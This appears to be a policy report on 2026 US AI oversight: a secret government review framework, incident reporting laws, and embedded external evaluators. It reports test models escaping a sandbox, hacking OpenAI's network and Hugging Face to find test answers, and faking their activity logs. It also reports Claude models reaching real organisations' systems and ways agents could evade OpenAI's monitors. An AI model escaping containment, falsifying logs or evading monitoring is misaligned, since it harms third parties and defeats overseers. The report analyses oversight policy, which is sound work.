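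On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, which took place the next day. The delay lasted only thirteen days, and OpenAI had accepted the original request without a public order. It is hard to know how freely it agreed, because a competitor had just lost its two best models for two weeks.

Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before its release later that month. By then, a model from each of the three best-known American developers had gone through some form of government review that summer, before the framework for such reviews existed.

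### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. The official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

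White House staff briefed companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's sources. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that uninvited companies knew nothing of its contents. The order doesn't require the White House to publish it.

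Most public information about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing. It reportedly covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. According to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the national security risk. Officials from several agencies would run the reviews, and developers would be expected to submit models that are nearly ready to launch.

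During the review, submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log every use, and the developer's employees would have limited access. If those reports are right, the framework partly addresses the problem of staff using a powerful model long before the government sees it. But the limits would last at most 30 days and apply only when the model is almost finished, by which time staff may already have used it for months.

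The day after the briefing, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The exemption spares their developers a delay, but testing before release is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. OpenAI could switch off GPT-5.6 if a serious problem appeared, but a developer that had published its weights could only warn people. Even if the framework had included open models, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably not have volunteered.

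Some companies that make open models wanted to be included. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and they weren't sure whether they could submit their own models. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, a Washington Examiner commentary, makes the broader complaint that large companies know the standards and can prepare for them while everyone else has to guess.

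The complaint is fair, though the extent of the exclusion is uncertain. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three largest developers, and some smaller ones attended the briefing. But nobody has published a list of those who have read the framework, and an anonymous official's statement is little reassurance to an excluded startup. Startups also have fewer lawyers and Washington staff who could find out informally.

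Others object to the secrecy itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", and Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from both left and right was asking for the text.

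In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but declined to name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and remained so on October 13, when Adam Conner wrote about it for Lawfare, a national security publication. The government does not appear to have released it since.

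### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead it. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

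The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last two go beyond the cyber capabilities that EO 14409 covers.

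Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

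At the October 15 meeting, however, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force is building on an accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding". A company could reasonably ask how late a "delayed notification" is, and what would happen to it if it sent one. After June, it could not assume that there would be no consequences.

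### Voluntary access or licensing in practice

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government already licenses advanced AI models in practice. He calls this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The center's August article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, makes the case in more detail.

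Conner writes that the steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although no single step creates a license. The export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. That threat appears to have influenced OpenAI, which went through a sequence of request and approval two weeks later.

People other than Trump's opponents also hold this view. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same charge on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its author had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order.

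The administration calls the framework voluntary, and the order supports that description. Clause 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as a licensing power, and the order sets no penalty for developers who stay out. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped such a system.

Courts offer less protection than that suggests. The export controls lasted eighteen days, less time than a lawsuit usually takes. A developer that needs government approval for its next launch also has reason not to sue over the last one. Anthropic did not go to court, though a customer did. Anthropic also had contracts and employees at stake, and was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk.

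Conner's description fits June and July well, when Anthropic could not offer two models until Lutnick agreed and OpenAI waited for approval before a broad launch. The fit is less clear for the period since August. No public evidence shows that the government has used the framework to refuse or delay a release, and officials may be running it exactly as described. Conner also fears favoritism, such as early access for only one political party. Secrecy makes this hard to rule out, but no one has shown that it has happened.

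The informal system usually demands less of companies than licensing would, but it also gives them less protection if they get into trouble. A license applicant normally knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law, and objected that the June directive did not follow one.

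*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, offers a third reading. It accepts that clause 3(c) rejects an "FDA for AI", but sees the benchmark as something a future mandatory system would need. If Congress later required reviews, the NSA would already have a way to decide which models to review.

Voluntary schemes can also become binding in practice without an act of Congress. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* compares the framework with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which began as voluntary cooperation and gained force when government buyers, insurers and auditors started expecting it. A bank might one day refuse to use a model that the government had not reviewed. That would also put pressure on the developer, but the bank could explain what it wanted, and the developer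 could look for other customers.

Pressure from the government is harder to avoid, and it can discourage the sharing that the framework depends on. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop giving information to CAISI if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. It suggests that the thresholds for restricting a model should not depend on what companies volunteer. Otherwise, a developer that finds a jailbreak a week before launch will want its lawyers to decide whether to tell the testers, while a developer that searched less thoroughly will have nothing to report.

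## Duties to report incidents

Under the voluntary arrangements, a developer's lawyers can decide that it is safest not to report an incident. An incident reporting duty removes that option, but only for events that lawmakers have listed in advance, so much depends on which events they list. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and no law clearly required OpenAI to tell a government. OpenAI announced the incident two days after detecting it.

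### How a reporting duty works

If criminals lock a power company's computers and demand a ransom, the company has a duty to report the attack only if the law covers that company and the attack fits the law's definition of a reportable event. Laws usually determine coverage by industry, size or the contracts a company holds. The definition has to be broad enough that the authority learns of serious attacks, but narrow enough that analysts don't spend their time on minor events such as phishing emails that nobody opened.

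The reporting deadline may run from the attack, from the day the company noticed it, or from the day the company concluded that it met the definition of a reportable incident. Companies can take months to notice an attack, so a deadline that runs from the attack could pass before the company knew about it. If the deadline runs from the company's conclusion, a reluctant company can delay it by putting off that conclusion.

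A report's usefulness depends on who receives it. CISA could warn other power companies, a regulator could open an investigation, and a public filing would reach investors and the attackers at the same time. The company will usually write more frankly if the law keeps its report out of lawsuits and public-records requests.

The law also needs a penalty for failing to report an attack, and the authority needs some way to find unreported attacks. A fine does little to deter a company from hiding an attack that only it and the criminals know about.

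### Federal rules on cyberattacks

JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains that Congress intended the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) partly to fill the gap left by the voluntary 2015 Act. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes the incident has happened.

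CIRCIA exempts these reports from public-records laws, bars their use in lawsuits and limits how regulators can use them, much as the 2015 Act does for shared indicators. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, and then ask the Justice Department to sue the company.

None of this applies until CISA's final rule takes effect, and the rule is late. Congress wanted it by the fall of 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA later aimed for May 2026 and then September. It has since sent the rule to the White House budget office, Wiley Rein reports in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands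 Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its incident form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

CIRCIA would probably cover the large AI developers. CISA's 2024 draft rule would apply to most companies in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that are too big to count as small businesses. Those sectors include information technology, though not AI. The final rule may differ. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, expect CISA to revise parts of the draft after the meetings it held with industry in June.

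Even under the draft, the duty would cover only some of what a developer knows. A developer would have to report a serious break-in to its own network, including one in which a thief copied a model's weights, but not a jailbreak or an alarming test score, because neither harms its systems. CIRCIA puts the duty on the company whose systems were harmed. If a developer's model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital has to report it, even though it may not know where the attack came from.

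A standard clause in defense contracts requires contractors to report incidents affecting certain sensitive defense information, or the systems that hold it, to the Defense Department within 72 hours. A contractor that fails to report risks losing the contract and facing a fraud suit. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, reports that a coming rule will set the same deadline for contractors across the government that handle sensitive unclassified information. An AI developer with a military contract has to monitor the systems it uses for that work, but the defense clause would usually not cover a separate research network.

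The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires disclosure for a different purpose, to inform investors. Since December 2023, a company with publicly traded shares has had to file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The attorney general can allow the company to file later if publication would endanger national security or public safety. The notice can contain little technical detail, since attackers can read it too. Privately held AI developers do not have to file one.

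### State laws written for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

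California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event
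- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behavior

The first item is surprisingly narrow. A developer would not have to report to California that foreign spies had copied the complete weights of its best model if nobody got hurt.

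According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and Cal OES will give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Each fine would be at most 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior after a report.

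SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if no incident has occurred. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The state could therefore learn about an unreleased model before anything goes wrong, but only if the developer has assessed that risk.

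New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the California and New York laws with a third from Illinois, SB 315. All three define a critical safety incident identically, so an event outside that definition does not have to be reported as one under any of them.

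### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a federal bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would create a reporting duty and give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order models shut down. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) focuses on the shutdown power.

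The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have Homeland Security write a rule requiring companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Its thresholds for harm, ten deaths or $100 million in damage, are much lower than California's. The bill would also cover some events that harm nobody, such as a model interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The duty would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

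Under the bill, a company that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day. Homeland Security could also subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. The bill exempts reports from public-records laws, but unlike CIRCIA, it has no clause barring their use in lawsuits.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That is sensible if the aim is to avoid a report every time testers deliberately provoke bad behavior. But the draft is dated July 13, three days before a break-in at Hugging Face became public, and its sponsors may not have considered a test that spilled into another company's network.

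Another House bill from July, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the three state laws' rules on incident reporting with a federal system. It would use the same computing threshold as California, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The incident at Hugging Face

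OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out of the environment and searched for the answers to the test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person told them to do this. An unreleased research model did most of it, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

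Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a security alert on July 19 prompted the company to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and published a first account on July 21.

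OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed models in training reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which the company had allowed. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing. The people handling the incident did not know how much the models had been communicating.

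The table counts each deadline from July 19, except that the SEC's assumes OpenAI judged the incident material on July 20.

| Rule | Did it require a report from OpenAI? | Recipient | Deadline if it had applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | No, the rule was not in force | CISA | July 22 |
| Defense Department contract clause | Only if the break-in affected defense information or systems holding it | Defense Department | July 22 |
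| SEC rule | No, OpenAI had no publicly traded shares | Investors and the public | July 24 |
| SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES | Cal OES | August 3 |
| RAISE Act | No, it takes effect in 2027 | New York Department of Financial Services | July 22 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, it is only a bill | Department of Homeland Security | August 3 |

OpenAI's public statement on July 21 came before every one of these deadlines. Nothing public suggests that the models reached defense information.

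The models' break-in to OpenAI's own network might have counted as an incident under CIRCIA, since they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI could have argued that software it was running on purpose was not an intruder. Hugging Face would have had a clearer duty to report, if it is large enough for the rule to apply.

SB 53 is the only law in force that lawmakers wrote for this kind of event. Nobody died or was injured, so only its provision on deception could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each part of that provision. The exception for tests probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But in July it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide their actions, and it was hard to show that a break-in with little financial damage meant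 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident did not meet the threshold (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Sixteen days later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. OpenAI itself now called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it revealed no greater risk. Cal OES did not announce a change of position, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI developer.

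That limit is reasonable, but California had to decide whether the incident was reportable before anyone had published the facts needed to decide. Arnold and Llerena argue that this order is backward because reports are meant to produce those facts.

The Kill Switch Act might not have done better. OpenAI could have argued that everything happened during structured testing. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The bill also applies the reporting duty only to technology that a company offers to others, which included GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

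When the reporting deadline starts matters more than whether it is three days or fifteen. If a 72-hour deadline had run from the security incident on July 5, OpenAI would have owed a report by July 8, before the models got into Hugging Face. That report might only have described an outage that the company thought it had fixed. One simpler trigger would be an unreleased model reaching the internet without permission during training or testing, which OpenAI would have had to notice but not understand. That trigger would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

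### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It published the cases on July 30. Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

In Anthropic's cases, unlike OpenAI's, Claude did not break out of anything. An outside company running the tests had left the internet connection on by mistake, while Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the three organizations had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test. She said the models used basic techniques and affected no customer data.

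These cases were even further from SB 53's definition, because Claude apparently believed it was still in the exercise and was not deceiving anyone. Guru said one of the models was also not a frontier model, so it may have been trained with too little computing power for the law to cover, though that would have made little difference to its victim.

Anthropic found the three cases because a competitor had published an account of its own failure. If a law counts the reporting deadline from the date of discovery, a developer faces no deadline for incidents it misses by not searching its old logs. A reporting duty would therefore work better if developers also had to monitor their tests and keep records of them.

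### Objections to reporting duties

Companies complain most about overlapping requirements. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, describes how a single incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. A panel held by the Government Accountability Office heard the same complaint. The staff who file these reports are often also working to remove the attackers from the network.

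National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot judge how well it fits until they see the rule. For AI incidents, SB 53 already offers part of a solution to overlapping requirements, since Cal OES can accept a report made under a federal standard instead of its own. No such standard exists yet, but overlap is a better argument for one shared form than for having no duty to report. Overlap was also not the problem in July, when no rule clearly applied to OpenAI.

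Hurried reports can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) first described the unreleased model as a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. The first account also left out the signs from May and early July. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI's full report came on August 26, more than five weeks after the alert.

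Hugging Face and other possible victims still benefited from the early version, because they could check their systems before the investigation was complete. CIRCIA will require companies to update their reports when they learn something substantial. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for AI, in which companies send a bare notice first if a full report would interfere with their response. Companies could put less urgent events into periodic reports, which would also give them less reason to rush their assessments before a launch.

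A more serious worry is that lawyers will decide what developers disclose. In its August report, OpenAI quoted the models' private reasoning and admitted that staff missed warnings, while SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description. A developer could decide to supply only what the form requires if anything it wrote might be used to support a fine. OpenAI also told the California hearing that it was already sharing lessons about safe testing with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. A company that feared prosecution might have been slower to share them.

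But OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, and the company chose its limits. The outside investigators agreed to review only the 18 days of activity ending on July 13, and not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. According to Mission Local, Reuters later connected OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but only OpenAI decided which events were severe enough to disclose.

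California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the incident even though the company had volunteered information about it. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that disclose incidents get more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A duty to report would reduce that disadvantage by making quiet companies report the same kind of event. Lawmakers could encourage frankness by keeping the report itself out of lawsuits, as CIRCIA does, while letting investigators obtain the same facts in other ways.

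OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Its request makes it harder for other developers to argue that a broader reporting duty would be too burdensome, although a company as large as OpenAI can handle paperwork that would strain a smaller rival. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A broader duty need not involve much paperwork. Requiring a short notice whenever a developer's model enters someone else's system without permission would have covered OpenAI's case and Anthropic's three, with no need to prove deception or wait for fifty casualties.

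## What mandatory review can do that voluntary sharing cannot

An incident report reaches a government after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer noticed. A reviewer with legal powers could examine a model during training, demand the test logs and stop the work. No federal agency has general authority to do this. EO 14409 disclaims any licensing power over AI models, and CAISI tests them only by agreement. Two senators proposed a compulsory program in September 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another in November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms the companies negotiated.

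### Six powers

Mandatory review could give a reviewer the power to cover every developer, choose what to examine, obtain evidence, set the timing, delay or block a model, and publish the results. Under voluntary sharing, the developer keeps these powers or lets others use some of them. The last column of the table gives, for each power, a case from 2026 in which it was missing.

| Power | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory review | What happened without it |
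|---|---|---|---|
| Covering every developer | Only willing developers take part | The law determines who takes part | In May, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement did not include xAI or any Chinese developer |
| Choosing what to examine | The developer has to agree to the scope | The reviewer sets the scope | METR and Redwood Research agreed to examine only 18 days of activity in the Hugging Face incident |
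| Obtaining evidence | The developer decides what to hand over | The reviewer can demand records and question staff | California decided the incident was not reportable before investigators revealed that the models had faked logs |
| Setting the timing | Review starts when the developer offers access | The law fixes the starting point | OpenAI's models were reaching the internet during training in May, and no outside reviewer was watching |
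| Delaying or blocking | The developer can ignore the findings | The authority can hold the model back | CAISI could not restrict Anthropic's models, so the Commerce Department used export controls |
| Publishing | The two sides agree on what the public sees | The law can require a public report | CAISI announced more than 40 evaluations without giving the results |

Mandatory review would fill some of these gaps better than others. US law can bind a Chinese developer that sells access to its model in the United States, but it can't stop the developer from posting the weights online for anyone to copy. Mandatory review also doesn't guarantee publication, because an agency could force a developer to hand over a model and then classify everything it learned.

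Mandatory review might help most with timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then its developer may have been using it internally for months. A test of the model alone also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants this kind of work, but the Hugging Face incident supports the argument. The research model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release, so a test before release would not have covered it.

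Mandatory review would leave several weaknesses of the sharing system in place. It would not bring back CISA's lost staff or the participants who left its automated feed. Requiring developers to report more software flaws would only give overworked open-source maintainers more reports to read.

### Why companies share too little

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, models how sharing affects what companies spend on security. In the model, a company on its own keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. When companies share, each benefits from some of what the others spend and can get the same protection for less money, so each spends less. They may end up more or less secure, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the cuts.

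Sharing information can benefit every company, but each company benefits more if it receives the others' information and withholds its own. Without a reward for sharing or a penalty for withholding, companies break their agreements to share, and all of them spend too little on security.

Suppose two AI developers each know a jailbreak that works on the other's model. Sharing it costs the sender $2 million in staff time and legal risk, and saves the recipient $5 million. If both share, each gains $3 million. If only one shares, it loses $2 million and the other gains $5 million. Each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither shares and both gain nothing.

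The members of the Frontier Model Forum can partly avoid this problem because the group is small (six members in May) and they deal with one another repeatedly. They would notice a member that received jailbreaks from the others for a year and never shared one. Free riding is harder to spot in CISA's automated feed, which has about a hundred participants and removes senders' names by default.

Developers have even less reason to share bad news about their own models. A rival that is told about a jailbreak may share something useful in return. But a developer that reports that its new model deceives testers could lose customers or be investigated, and the people who benefit most are those the model might have harmed, who will probably never know and can't give it anything in return. A voluntary channel will therefore tend to get more reports about outside attackers than about developers' own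 failures.

### When silence reveals bad news

Another economic argument suggests that companies should reveal bad news anyway. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that buyers can draw conclusions from a company's silence, so under the right conditions nearly every company does better by disclosing what it knows.

Suppose five developers test how often their safeguards stop requests for help with hacking, and the results are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A hospital that wants to buy a model knows the five results but not which developer got which. If no developer publishes its result, the hospital's best guess for each is the average, 50%.

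The developers at 90% and 70% look better if they publish, so they do. The other three average 30%, which gives the developer at 50% a reason to publish too. The remaining two average 20%, so the one at 30% publishes. The hospital now knows that the silent developer scored 10%, even though no one forced that developer to disclose its score.

This works only if the hospital knows that every developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when it doesn't, those with poor results can benefit from staying silent. Suppose there are ten developers, of which five got the results above and five never ran the test, though their safeguards are just as good on average. If the developers at 30% and 10% stay silent, the hospital can't tell them apart from the five that have no result. Its best guess for each of the seven is (5 × 50 + 30 + 10) ÷ 7, or about 41%. Both look better than they are, so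 neither has a reason to disclose its result.

The same uncertainty gives developers a reason not to search their test logs for break-ins. Before July 2026, outsiders had little way of knowing whether a developer had searched. OpenAI's disclosure made the question hard for other developers to avoid, and Anthropic published three cases of its own nine days later. This looks a little like the effect Grossman and Milgrom described, although Anthropic may simply have learned what to search for.

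The argument also holds only if outsiders can check and compare results. Without accepted tests, a developer can run several and publish the one that makes it look best. Publishing must also have few drawbacks for the developer. A developer with strong safeguards might still withhold a detailed report because it would help attackers or reveal plans for its next product, so withholding a report doesn't always indicate weak safeguards.

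Readers also have to be suspicious enough of missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested this in a laboratory disclosure game. Senders hid bad results more often than the theory predicts, and receivers were not skeptical enough about what they withheld.

Finally, the argument assumes that a company wants every reader to draw the same conclusion. A model's high score on a hacking test may attract a security firm that wants to use the model to search for flaws, but alarm an official who could restrict it. The developer might disclose the score to the firm and hide it from the official.

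A mandatory review could require every developer to run the same test and give the result to a reviewer. The reviewer could keep dangerous details, such as the attack prompts, secret and show a hospital only a short rating.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can also invite outsiders in. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in AI and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summed up one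 of its terms as "police yourselves".

#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff get access similar to an employee's, and the company compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

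METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) read the full text and gave its opinion of what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

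Redaction is less of a problem when an outsider has read the deleted passages, because the outsider can tell the public whether the company's reasons for deleting them were good. The outsider still has to trust that the company supplied the right documents. METR warned in connection with the 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Six people inside the company can check much more, but unlike a bank examiner, they have no legal power to demand a file.

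#### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Their assignments differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Stated length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test its monitoring | Not stated |
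| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", under which its staff see only what the assessment needs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflicts of interest, disputes and publication delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work onsite and give their findings to both OpenAI and the public.

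The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can ask for redactions, even of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its findings.

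A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer says the company ignored an alarm. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the alarm in the records it can access, the public will read only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but credits OpenAI with choosing credible organizations when nobody was forcing it to. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion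 and that Goodfire turned it down.

Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

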